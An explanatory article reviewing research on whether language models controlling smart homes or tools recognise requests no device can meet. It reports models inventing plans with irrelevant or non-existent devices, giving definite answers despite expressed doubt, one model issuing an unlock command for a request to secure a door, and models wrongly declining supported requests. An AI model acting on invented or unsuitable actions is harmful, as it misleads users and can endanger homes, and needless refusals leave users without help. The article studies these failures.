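# Checking whether any device fits a request before a language model acts

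## Language models that control devices, and requests no device can meet

In a smart home, lights, heating, locks or appliances accept commands over a network. For years, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa needed set phrases, or routines that the owner programmed by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, loosen that requirement. In an example from Amazon's help page *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a customer remarks "It's dark in this room", and Alexa adjusts the lighting there.

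A language model that can act on a remark can also act on a request that no device can meet. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the command "stop cleaning after sunset" in a simulated home with no device that cleans. GPT-4 produced a plan to send the living-room loudspeaker a command at sunset to stop the cleaning.

One remedy is to decide, before acting, whether any device in the home can meet the request, and to decline if none can. Declining means taking no action and telling the user so, with or without asking a question. This decision is called a relevance check, or relevance gate.

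### From a request to a device

King and colleagues built a prototype that uses the usual arrangement. The model receives one block of text containing instructions, the user's request and a device list, which is a machine-readable record of the rooms, the devices in them and the settings each device accepts. The model replies with an action plan, a structured output that names devices and the settings to apply. Ordinary software then extracts the plan from the reply and turns each changed setting into a call to the device's programming interface.

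A device list for a small home that has only lights might look like this:

```
{
  "livingroom": {
    "overhead_light": { "on": true,  "brightness": 60, "range": [0, 100] },
    "reading_lamp":   { "on": false, "brightness": 40, "range": [0, 100] }
  },
  "bedroom": {
    "overhead_light": { "on": false, "brightness": 80, "range": [0, 100] }
  },
  "kitchen": {
    "overhead_light": { "on": false }
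  }
}
```

For the request "turn on the kitchen light", the plan is a copy of the kitchen entry with "on" set to true. Formats vary. In *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test set, the model writes the call directly as room, device and method, like `kitchen.light.turn_on()`. A sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists each light with its current state, brightness, permitted range and colour.

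Real products follow the same pattern with more components. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation platform, gives the model a set of tools, which are functions it can call. The platform validates the arguments of each call, runs the tool and returns the result, or an error if the tool fails. Amazon says Alexa+ works through "experts", its word for groups of systems, interfaces and instructions that each handle one type of task.

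The device list gives the model little information besides names. King and colleagues point out that a generic smart plug becomes useful for new purposes if the owner calls it `humidifier_plug`. The list also doesn't record which devices are missing. No line in the example above reads "thermostat: none", so a model can establish that the home has no thermostat only by checking the whole list. That is easy with four lights, but each home in HomeBench has at least 47 devices, and the largest in *SMH-Bench* (2026), another simulated test, has 135 devices in 31 rooms.

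### Commands and goals

"Turn on the kitchen light" is an explicit command that names the device and the action, so carrying it out is close to looking up a word in a table. "Make it cozy" is a goal that describes a result and leaves the means open. King and colleagues place requests on a scale between the two, from "turn on the kitchen light at 8am", which specifies everything, through "lighten up the kitchen in the morning", which hints at the device, to "help me wake up", which specifies nothing.

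A lookup does not work for goals, because no device is called "cozy". The model has to connect coziness with soft light, warmth or music, and then check which of those the home can supply. The lights-only home can supply soft light, so dimming the living-room lamp is a sensible answer. "Help me cool off" is phrased similarly and is just as vague, but no device in that home can help, and the model can only tell the two requests apart by checking the device list.

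Whether a request can be met can also depend on what a particular machine can do. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), a study of robots that take spoken instructions, gives the example of "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. A cooking robot should make coffee, a cleaning robot may be unable to help, and a massage robot may need to ask what sort of help the person wants.

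A device can help with a request even when the connection is indirect. When asked to "help me lower my power bill" in a home with only lights, GPT-4 proposed switching off lights in rooms where the sensors had detected no motion for a while, and the people who rated the plan liked it. A system that refused every request without an obvious device would miss plans like this one. The relevance check therefore has to accept the power-bill plan while still rejecting the loudspeaker.

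### Three kinds of unsupported request

An unsupported request is one that the available devices cannot meet. It comes in three kinds, which the lights-only home can illustrate:

- No device is relevant to the goal: "help me cool off".
- The request names a device that is absent: "turn on the bedroom air conditioner".
- The device exists but lacks the function: "dim the kitchen light", when the kitchen light can only go on and off.

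Researchers classify these requests differently, which makes their results harder to compare than they look. Li and colleagues built HomeBench's impossible instructions from non-existent devices and missing methods, so the test covers the second and third kinds but provides little evidence about open-ended goals. The expected output for an impossible instruction is the string `error_input`. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, divide the cases of absence more finely, checking in turn whether the room exists, whether the device is in that room, and whether it has the capability.

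Like a missing function, a limit on a device's settings can make a request impossible, though it is harder to notice. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) includes the request "set the balcony light to 150%", which a list of permitted ranges is enough to rule out. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated test, has a harder case, in which the user complains that "the living room feels like a sauna" while every cooling device is already running at its highest setting. These devices have the right function but can't cool the room any further, and a check can detect this only by reading their current state. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) counts such physical limits as a separate cause of infeasibility, alongside non-existent devices and impossible timing.

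Three other situations resemble an unsupported request and need different treatment.

A request is ambiguous when more than one device fits it and unsupported when none does. Masood and colleagues gave "turn off the light" to three sizes of a small language model, Qwen2.5, in a home with one light in the living room and one on the balcony. All three switched off the living-room light. The right response was to ask which light the user meant, because the answer would have identified the device. Asking would not help with a request for an air conditioner in a home without one, since no answer could make the request possible. Scoring often hides this difference. In the same test, the correct output is `error_input` for both the ambiguous light request and a request for an air conditioner that the home does not have.

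A device may be able to carry out a harmful request. If someone wants the bedroom light to flash all night so that a flatmate cannot sleep, the light can do it, and the question is whether the system should comply. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that do not decline when they should, treats malicious instructions as a separate field of research and tests only benign ones.

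A device can also fail during use. For example, the kitchen light may be on the list and the request clear, but the bulb turns out to be dead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents, distinguishes insufficient tools from tool failure by when the problem becomes visible. An agent can see from the tool list, before its first call, that its tools are insufficient. It discovers a tool failure only after trying the tool, and should then stop if no substitute exists. A relevance check deals with insufficient tools but cannot detect a tool failure.

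### What the check returns, and how to score it

The relevance check is a function of two inputs, the user's goal *g* and the device list *D*:

> check(*g*, *D*) = "proceed" if at least one device in *D* can serve *g*; otherwise "decline"

King and colleagues' Sasha system introduced to smart homes a check for whether any device fits a request. The planner picks the device and the setting. The check also differs from testing whether a plan is valid. In the sunset example, confirming that the loudspeaker existed would not have exposed the mistake, because it was a real device in the home.

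The check can go wrong in two directions. A false positive occurs when the system acts although no device fits. A false negative occurs when the system declines although a device fits. King and colleagues count both as shares of all requests:

> FP = (unsupported requests on which the system acts) / (all requests)
>
> FN = (supported requests that the system declines) / (all requests)
>
> accuracy = 1 − (FP + FN)

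FP is calculated over all requests, so it is lower than the share of unsupported requests that the system wrongly acts on. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are unsupported, and the system acts on 16 of those and on all 60 supported ones. FP is then 16/100, or 0.16, FN is zero and accuracy is 0.84. But only the unsupported requests test whether the system can decline, and it fails on 16 of those 40, or 40%.

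Two systems that make no judgement at all give a sense of scale:

| System | Acts on unsupported (of 40) | Declines supported (of 60) | FP | FN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Always acts | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always declines | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These scores depend on the mix of requests. If only 10 of the 100 were unsupported, a system that always acted would have an accuracy of 0.90. The system in the example would have an FP of 0.04, even though it would still fail on 40% of the unsupported requests. FP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsupported requests.

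King and colleagues measured the 0.16 for GPT-4, with no false negatives, before they added a separate check. The 40 is an assumption for the example, but their other results put a lower bound on the true number. GPT-3.5 had an FP of 0.32 on the same requests, so at least 32% of them must have been unsupported. GPT-4 therefore failed on at most half of the unsupported requests, and on a smaller share if more than 32% of requests were unsupported.

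Accuracy in this sense is also limited because it measures only whether the system was right to act at all, not whether it chose a suitable device. If the home has a thermostat and the system responds to "help me cool off" by turning on the television, the response is neither a false positive (a relevant device exists) nor a false negative (the system acted), so it counts as a success. King and colleagues use a separate relevance score for the choice of devices.

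Somebody also has to decide which requests count as supported, and people disagree. King and colleagues sorted requests into categories such as temperature, lighting and security, and identified the relevant device types for each category from automation routines that people had installed in their homes. When GPT-4 responded to "let the guest in" by turning on the entrance light in a home with only lights, one rater was satisfied that it had used the most useful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted the system to report that it could not open the door.

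Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of the mix by testing tasks in pairs. Each task has a feasible version and a version with one change that makes it wrong to act. Their measure, paired accuracy, gives credit only if the system completes the first and declines the second. A system that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

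All of these measures count every mistake equally, but in a home some mistakes do much more harm than others. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but a wrong command can turn on an oven when no one is there to notice, or leave the front door unlocked all night. Masood and colleagues name both dangers, and something close to the second occurred in their small test. Given "good night, secure the front door", the largest of the three models wrote a command to unlock the door, followed by one to lock it.

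Some platforms already treat devices differently for this reason. Google's developer page *Secondary User Verification* describes how a device maker can have Google Assistant require a confirmation or a PIN before it opens a door, and skip that step for a light. This check can stop a mistaken plan, but only if the device's maker has turned it on and the person who hears the question notices that the door had nothing to do with the request.

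## The plans models invent when no device fits

The loudspeaker plan comes from the first systematic study of this failure, but the same researchers had already seen the problem in a pilot. In *Get ready for a party*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 three commands in each of three simulated homes and repeated every combination ten times. When the command was "I am tired", GPT-3 turned on all the lights in nearly every trial. They also connected the model to a real living room with three coloured lights and a stereo. In response to "I'm cold", GPT-3 set the lights to warm white and switched on the stereo.

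The pilot's prompt may explain these responses, because it gave GPT-3 no way to decline. It listed the devices, quoted the command and told the model to change the device state "as appropriate".

For the Sasha study, King and colleagues added an option to decline. If the home had relevant devices, the model was to return the status "success" with the new settings and a short explanation. "If there are no devices relevant to the user command", it was to return only the status "failure". The models still invented plans, even though declining was the shortest possible answer. A refusal took as few as 8 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while the longest plan took 566.

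### Forty commands in three homes

King and colleagues based the commands on routines from IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a service on which users program their own automation routines. They reasoned that popular routines reflected goals that existing assistants could not meet without manual work. They wrote 40 commands in seven categories, such as temperature, security and robot control, and each left the device, the action or the trigger unspecified. Eighteen ask for something now ("help me cool off") and 22 ask for a lasting routine ("lock the door when I leave").

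The three simulated homes had the same floor plan and sensors, and differed only in their devices. The sparsest had lights. The middle home added climate control and entertainment devices, including a thermostat, a television and the loudspeaker. The fullest also had security devices, a robot vacuum and appliances such as a coffee pot.

Running every command in every home gave 120 responses from GPT-4. Twenty people rated 30 responses each, so every response received five ratings. Raters saw a picture of the home, the command and a description of what the home did, then rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale and gave a reason. The group was small and recruited by email and word of mouth, and 16 of the 20 called themselves moderately or very familiar with smart homes. They also judged descriptions of the results without experiencing them.

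Raters were consistently pleased with 47% of the plans and consistently displeased with 13%. The 13% included the loudspeaker plan, about which one rater wrote, "Speakers do not clean". It also included GPT-4's plan for "don't clean when people are here" in the lights-only home. The plan was to turn off a cleaning robot, which the home did not have, whenever a sensor detected motion in the entry.

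People can miss an invented device even when they are looking at a picture of the home. Given the request "turn the heat off when it's hot outside", again in the lights-only home, GPT-4 planned to turn off a heating system that was not there. The paper prints only one rater's comment on this plan, and that rater objected only that "hot" would need a definition.

The raters disagreed on the remaining 40% of plans. For example, when GPT-4 turned on the entry light for "let the guest in", one rater was satisfied, one wanted a refusal, and a third was neutral, writing that a light "helps the guest enter, but that's different from letting them in".

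These raters disagreed about whether a partial substitute is better than no action. King and colleagues describe another plan, in which a tired user of the lights-only home asks for coffee. Without a relevance check, the model turns on the same entry light, "to help you get ready for your coffee". Both plans use a light in place of a missing device, but the light helps an arriving guest a little and does nothing for someone who wants coffee. Relevance is therefore a matter of degree, and a check that can only proceed or decline needs a cutoff. A reply that reported the missing lock and offered the light might have satisfied both groups of raters, but the prompt had no status for a partial answer.

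### Seven ways a plan goes wrong

Of the 600 ratings, 325 were below "very satisfied". Three researchers read the reasons people gave for these lower ratings and sorted the complaints into seven failure modes. Their agreement was acceptable, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

1. **No option exists:** the plan uses an irrelevant device, and the home has no better one.
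2. **Option exists:** the home has a relevant device, but the system declines or leaves that device out.
3. **Extra:** the plan adds unnecessary devices to the relevant ones.
4. **Hallucinated:** the plan uses a device that the home does not have.
5. **Setting:** the device is right and its setting is questionable, such as full brightness at any hour.
6. **Suboptimal sensor:** a routine relies on a poor signal, such as motion in the entry to tell whether anyone is home.
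7. **Trigger value:** the condition that starts a routine is vague or illogical.

A relevance check is meant to prevent the two failure modes "no option exists" and "hallucinated." In the first, the model substitutes a real device that does not serve the goal, like the loudspeaker. In the second, it invents a device, like the cleaning robot. In a working home, a plan that relies on an invented device fails because nothing can receive the command, but a command to a substituted device can succeed and turn on a light or stereo for no good reason.

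The same request can produce either mistake. When Masood and colleagues asked for the bedroom air conditioner in a home without one, two small models set the living-room thermostat instead, and a third wrote a command to switch on the missing air conditioner. Two other papers describe similar behaviour but don't measure how common it is. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, warn that a model preparing a bedroom for sleep may plan to adjust smart blinds that aren't installed. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, note that small models may read too much into even simple commands.

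### How often the models acted anyway

King and colleagues ran the same commands through GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The paper does not give the number of unsupported requests, which is needed to work out how often each model failed when it should have declined, but the list of commands allows an estimate. The lights-only home cannot support 24 of the 40 commands because it has nothing for temperature, security, robot control or other appliances. The middle home can also handle temperature, which leaves 18 unsupported. The fullest home covers all seven categories. In total, about 42 of the 120 requests are unsupported, or 35%.

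The last two columns below use this estimate, which is consistent with the minimum of 32% that GPT-3.5's errors imply:

| Model | FP | FN | Unsupported requests acted on | Supported requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.00 | about 45% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.00 | about 90% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.07 | about 80% | about 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.28 | 0.09 | about 80% | about 14% |

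GPT-3.5 almost never declined a request. GPT-4 declined a little more than half of the requests that no device in the home could meet, and it never declined a supported one. Llama 2 declined about 20% of the unsupported requests but also 11% to 14% of the supported ones, so its refusals were only loosely related to the devices in the home. Its false positive rate is lower than GPT-3.5's, but this is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Its figures are also less reliable, because 38% of the smaller Llama 2 model's responses and 19% of the larger one's were not usable plans.

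Chance does not seem to explain the invented plans. King and colleagues ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. GPT-4's false positive rate was 0.16 at both, and no other model's rate moved by more than 0.01. If chance had produced the plans, the lower temperature should have removed many of them.

The scoring is probably too strict in places. On the estimate above, "let me know when there's a visitor" counts as unsupported in the lights-only home, but the IFTTT routine the paper lists beside this command turns on the lights when something moves at the door. A model that proposed that routine would have been counted as a false positive. GPT-4's 45% therefore includes any sensible plans like this, along with the absurd ones.

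All four models date from 2023 or earlier and are now several generations old. Their rates are a baseline for judging remedies, but they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant makes the same mistake.

### What the raters punished

Plans with a substituted device had the lowest average rating of the seven failure modes, and plans with a hallucinated device had the second lowest. King and colleagues also found that false positives went with lower ratings across all the plans. Kendall's tau-b, a correlation that compares pairs of items and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.42, and the probability that a link this strong would arise by chance was about 0.00000004.

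A value of −0.42 looks moderate, but it is close to the strongest result that these data could give. A plan either is a false positive or is not, and with only two values most pairs of plans are tied. GPT-4's rate of 0.16 means 19 false positives among 120 responses. If every one of those 19 had a lower rating than every one of the other 101, and no two ratings were equal, the size of tau-b would still be only

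> √( (19 × 101) / (120 × 119 / 2) ) ≈ 0.52

Ties among the ratings raise this ceiling slightly. A correlation of −0.42 means that a randomly chosen false positive would be rated lower than another randomly chosen response roughly 85% to 90% of the time.

This correlation supports the view that people dislike invented plans, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer refusals. The other 101 responses include both good plans for supported requests and correct refusals, and the correlation does not separate them. No rater compared a refusal with an invented plan for the same request in the same home. The best evidence that people prefer refusals is in the written comments, such as the one from a rater who wanted the home to say it could not open the door.

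### The relevance score

To judge the choice of devices, King and colleagues give each plan a relevance score between −1 and 1, which is meant to be high when the plan's devices suit the goal. The formula in the paper is

> r = (|T ∩ H| − |T \ H|) / |T|

where *T* is the set of categories that the plan's devices belong to, and *H* is the set of categories that the home supports. The first term counts categories that appear in both sets, and the second counts those in the plan but not in the home.

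This formula doesn't include the user's goal. The loudspeaker belongs to a category that the middle home supports, so the plan to make it stop cleaning would score (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Only a hallucinated device could lower a score. The researchers can't have calculated their results this way, because their charts show scores of −1 for plans that used only irrelevant devices. They probably compared the plan with the devices relevant to the goal, which means replacing *H* with a set *R* of relevant devices and letting *T* stand for the devices themselves. The loudspeaker plan then scores (0 − 1)/1 = −1. A plan that answers "help me cool off" with the thermostat and a lamp scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

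The text and the results table also disagree. In the text, GPT-4 has the best relevance score, 0.63, at a temperature of 0.7. In the table, 0.63 belongs to a temperature of 0, and the score at 0.7 is 0.67. The ranking survives either way, since GPT-3.5 scored 0.30 at most and Llama 2 no more than 0.21. But with the formula in doubt, small differences in this score, between settings or between versions of a system, should carry little weight. (A smaller slip concerns the missing cleaning robot, which the tables place in the lights-only home and the text in the middle one. Neither home has a robot.)

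### Sparse homes and full homes

The type of mistake changed with the amount of equipment in the home. In the lights-only home, relevance scores were often at either extreme. When the request was about lighting, GPT-4 used the lights and had no unnecessary devices to add, so it scored 1.0 in several categories. When the lights could not serve the goal, it either declined or produced a plan that scored −1.0 because it used only irrelevant devices.

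As the homes gained devices, plans were less often absurd but more often bloated. When a home could meet the request, raters complained most often about extra devices. Raters also began to expect more. In the home with the most devices, GPT-4 answered "make it less stuffy in here" by setting the thermostat to 70 degrees, and one rater pointed out that the diffuser would have helped too.

Extra devices and substituted devices are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the middle home, GPT-4 responded to "give me some privacy" by turning off all the lights and audio devices. One rater wanted the lights left on, and the researchers classified the complaint as one about extra devices. But the routine behind this command operates window blinds, which the middle home lacks, so the same plan probably counts as a false positive in the error rates.

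A model can produce fewer false positives in a well-equipped home without being any better at recognising what it cannot do, because fewer requests there are unsupported. By the estimate above, the number of unsupported requests falls from 24 in the sparsest home to 18 in the middle one and none in the fullest, where a false positive is therefore impossible however poor the model's judgement. A fair test would need requests that even the fullest home could not meet. The 40 commands include none, because King and colleagues left out the IFTTT categories, such as gardening, for which their homes had no devices.

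## Why models use a tool that does not fit

King and colleagues recorded the plans that models invented but did not investigate why. Later research on tool-using software and simulated robots points to three causes. The details of a request may fit the wrong tool, training in reasoning may make a model less likely to decline, or the model may act as if everything the task needs is present. None of this research used a smart home, but a device function is a kind of tool, and the mistakes look much the same.

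### A request whose details fit the wrong tool

Suppose a user asks whether "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The model's only tool checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games. Each call must supply two parameters, a game title and a region. The request contains both, so the model can write a well-formed call even though the tool checks the wrong store.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* to illustrate structural alignment bias, their term for a tendency to call a tool that is structurally aligned with a request even when it does not serve the user's goal. A request and a tool are structurally aligned if the request's details match the tool's parameters one to one, with nothing left over on either side.

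Earlier tests mostly missed this problem because they paired each request with a random tool. A random tool's parameters rarely fit the request, so a model could pass by noticing that mismatch, without judging whether the tool was relevant.

The researchers built a test set, SABEval, to separate the two. They took tools from existing test sets and replaced the specific subject of each with a placeholder, which gave 101 templates. They then filled in each placeholder in different ways to produce a family of about nine sibling tools with identical parameters but different purposes. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with a sibling of the tool it was meant for. Ten sibling pairs per template and five requests per pair make 5,050 cases. No case has a valid tool, so every call is an error.

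They tested five small open models: three sizes of Qwen3, and two models that other developers had tuned for tool use from Llama 3.1 8B. ("8B" means the model has 8 billion internal parameters, which are unrelated to a tool's parameters.) They also made harder versions of the test by adding up to four parameters to each tool and matching details to the requests. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model began a call.

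| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool with four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5 8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool 8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

The jump between the first two columns doesn't prove that the parameters are to blame. A sibling tool is also much closer to the request in subject: a Nintendo shop resembles a PlayStation shop far more than a random tool does. So the researchers ran a second experiment that left the tool's purpose alone and changed one parameter, in three ways:

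- **Substitution:** they replaced "region" with a different parameter, such as whether to include add-on content. "Canadian" now has nowhere to go, and the request has no value for the new parameter.
- **Removal:** they deleted "region", so one detail of the request has nowhere to go.
- **Addition:** they kept both parameters and added a third, which the request does not fill.

Qwen3 8B began a call in 53% of the unmodified cases. The rate fell to 46% after an addition, 26% after a removal and 23% after a substitution. The order was the same for every size of Qwen3, including the 32B version, which had the highest rate in unmodified cases (62%). For Watt-Tool, substitution eliminated 83% of the wrong calls.

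Only the parameters changed, so this is good evidence that their fit causes wrong calls. It isn't the only cause, because after a substitution Qwen3 8B still called the wrong tool in 23% of cases, compared with 0.04% for random tools. These remaining calls could come from the parameters that still matched, such as the game title, or from the similar subject, and the experiment can't separate the two. Adding a parameter had only a weak effect, which is worrying for anyone who relies on required parameters as a safeguard. The models often began a call even though the user had not supplied all the values.

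Similar wording alone doesn't explain the bias. If models called any tool whose text resembled the request, closer wording should lead to more wrong calls. To test this, the researchers moved details from the tool's parameters into its description. For instance, a tool that recommended sandals and took the customer's gender as a parameter became a tool that recommended men's sandals. With four details moved, the average similarity between tool and request rose from 52 to 63 on a 100-point scale, but Qwen3 14B's wrong calls fell from 90% to 71%.

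### Two competing pathways

The same paper examines the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers estimated how much each connection contributed to the model's tendency to start a call rather than a refusal. They then repeated the estimate on two edited versions of the case, one with the correct tool swapped in and the other with a parameter substituted.

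Comparing the versions revealed two small sets of connections, called the semantic and structural pathways. The semantic pathway responds to the tool's purpose and makes the model more likely to refuse an irrelevant tool. The structural pathway responds to how well the parameters fit and makes the model more likely to call the tool. When a model wrongly called a tool, its structural pathway was stronger and its semantic pathway weaker than when it refused.

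That evidence is correlational, but the researchers also changed the pathways directly. They multiplied attention along the semantic pathway by between 1.1 and 1.5 and along the structural pathway by between 0.5 and 0.9, choosing the values separately for each model. They then tested the models on tools they had not used to find the pathways. Averaged over the five models and all versions of the test, wrong calls fell from 56% to 11%. Adding the sentence "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt reduced them only to 45%. On a separate test of ordinary tool use, no model's accuracy changed by more than four percentage points.

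This makes structural alignment the best-supported of the three explanations, since changing either the tool or the model's internals shifted the behaviour in the predicted direction. Liu, Lin and colleagues leave open whether the bias arises when a model first learns from general text or later, when developers train it to use tools. The remedy requires access to the model's internals, which the maker of a home product usually won't have if it rents the model from another company.

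In a side experiment, the researchers tried an obvious alternative, showing Qwen3 8B a complete example of a tool, an unsuitable request and a correct refusal. Wrong calls rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers suggest that another full example of matching details made the bias worse, even though it ended in a refusal.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current assistants. The models were small, and in the main experiments the researchers switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In an appendix, they switched it on for a sample of ten templates. Wrong calls fell from 47% to 31% for the 8B model and from 51% to 29% for the 14B model, which are still high rates. Larger and newer models vary widely on the related problem of a missing tool. In the AgentAbstain test, which pairs two versions of each task, Liu, Zhang and colleagues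 found that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 97% of the missing-tool pairs, and GPT-5.1 in 41%.

### Training a model to reason

Although thinking may reduce wrong calls, *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) argues that models with more training in reasoning are less safe. Its test covers 296 tools, each with two requests that only that tool could answer. In the no-tool condition, the user asks the model to use a named tool that it does not have. In the distractor condition, the user describes a task and the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

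A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model used the irrelevant tool, claimed to use a missing one or tried to create one. It also counted any direct answer to the question, because without the missing tool the model could only have invented it.

In the first of the paper's four experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Qwen2.5 7B on tasks that require reasoning and a series of tool calls. Its score on those tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 35% to 90% in the no-tool condition and from 55% to 100% in the distractor condition.

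The second experiment used the same kind of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates again climbed steadily as the model improved at maths, which overpractice with tools can't explain.

For the third, the researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same families. Some of the reasoning versions had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and others had a thinking mode that the researchers could switch on. The reasoning version did worse every time, though often not by much:

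| Ordinary version → reasoning version | No tool (%) | Distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 → K2 Thinking | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

With 296 requests, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to four extra responses.

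In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by repeating the tool training without the step in which the model thinks before acting. Hallucinations rose only to 41% and 64%. They also checked whether the fully trained model had simply become worse at following instructions. Its score on a standard test of instruction following fell slightly, from 62 to 60, while its score on an independent test of tool calling rose from 14 to 24.

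The comparison in the fourth experiment is weaker than it looks because the model that trained without thinking also learned much less. Its task score rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the other model's reached 0.45. Perhaps hallucination rises with the amount a model learns from this kind of training, whether or not it thinks first. The experiments show that the training caused the increase in hallucination, but they don't establish that reasoning was the part responsible. The paper says only that reasoning is "most closely associated" with the increase.

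The prompt may also have contributed. In the distractor condition, it included an instruction to "conduct function calling" and described no way to decline, much like the prompt in King and colleagues' pilot.

Yin and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations before and after training. After the maths training, representations of maths problems had barely changed, while those of tool requests had shifted considerably, which the researchers interpret as damage to the model's handling of tools. A result in their appendix complicates this interpretation, because after the tool training both kinds of representation shifted by similar amounts, although hallucinations had reached 90% and 100%. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a complete causal account, and this part of the evidence is correlational.

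They tried two remedies on the tool-trained model:

| | No tool (%) | Distractor (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After tool training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour one from each pair. Here it taught the model to favour an honest admission over an invented tool, and a correct call over a needless refusal. This removed a good share of the hallucinations but also about half of the model's gain in task score, and the model still hallucinated more than before its tool training. The paper calls this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two remedies on one 7B model, particularly since the pathway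 adjustment above reduced a related error with little loss of capability.

### Does thinking help or hurt?

Thinking had opposite effects on Qwen3 8B in the two papers. Switching it on reduced wrong calls from 47% to 31% on SABEval but raised hallucinations from 36% to 57% in the other paper's test with a distractor tool. Part of the difference is probably due to the tests measuring different things. SABEval counts only whether the model starts a call, and with random tools and thinking off, Qwen3 8B almost never did. Many of its errors in the distractor condition may therefore be invented answers, or calls that the prompt encouraged. Thinking might help a model recognize that a tool is wrong while also making it more likely to produce a call or an answer anyway, but neither paper tests this.

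Evidence from questions without tools tends to support *The Reasoning Trap*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is how often a model withholds a definite answer to these questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models that developers had built them from. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of their reasoning training.

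Two further tests make it more likely that reasoning training is the cause:

- The researchers limited the thinking of one model, s1.1, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, its answers became more accurate, while its abstention either failed to improve or got worse, depending on the dataset. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)
- They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages and then fell after the last, which was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

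The models often noticed the problem, but they expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which were definite. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar gap. Thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, depending on the model and test, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models, but their confidence did not match their accuracy any better.

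Models may use a tool that does not fit because of how training rewards them. In typical maths training, a correct number earns a reward, while a wrong number and "I can't tell" both earn nothing, so guessing never lowers the reward. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that this teaches models always to produce an output, and that the habit carries over to requests for missing tools. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect something similar. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per maths problem during training that rewarded only the final answer, which also fits this explanation. However, Ravikumar's paper includes no experiment. The direct test would be to repeat the training in *The Reasoning Trap* with some reward for declining, which neither Yin and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues did.

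Other evidence suggests that thinking reduces hallucination. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking models hallucinated in 6% to 21% of answers about a simulated computer terminal, and standard models in 26% to 57%. The comparison was uneven because the thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the standard models only 256. On questions that could not be answered from the available information, more thinking had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with it, while GPT-5.5 did worse at three of its four thinking levels than with no thinking.

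Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that rewarding only finished answers in training can make a model less willing to decline, but much weaker evidence that thinking before responding to a particular request does harm.

### Objects the task seems to need

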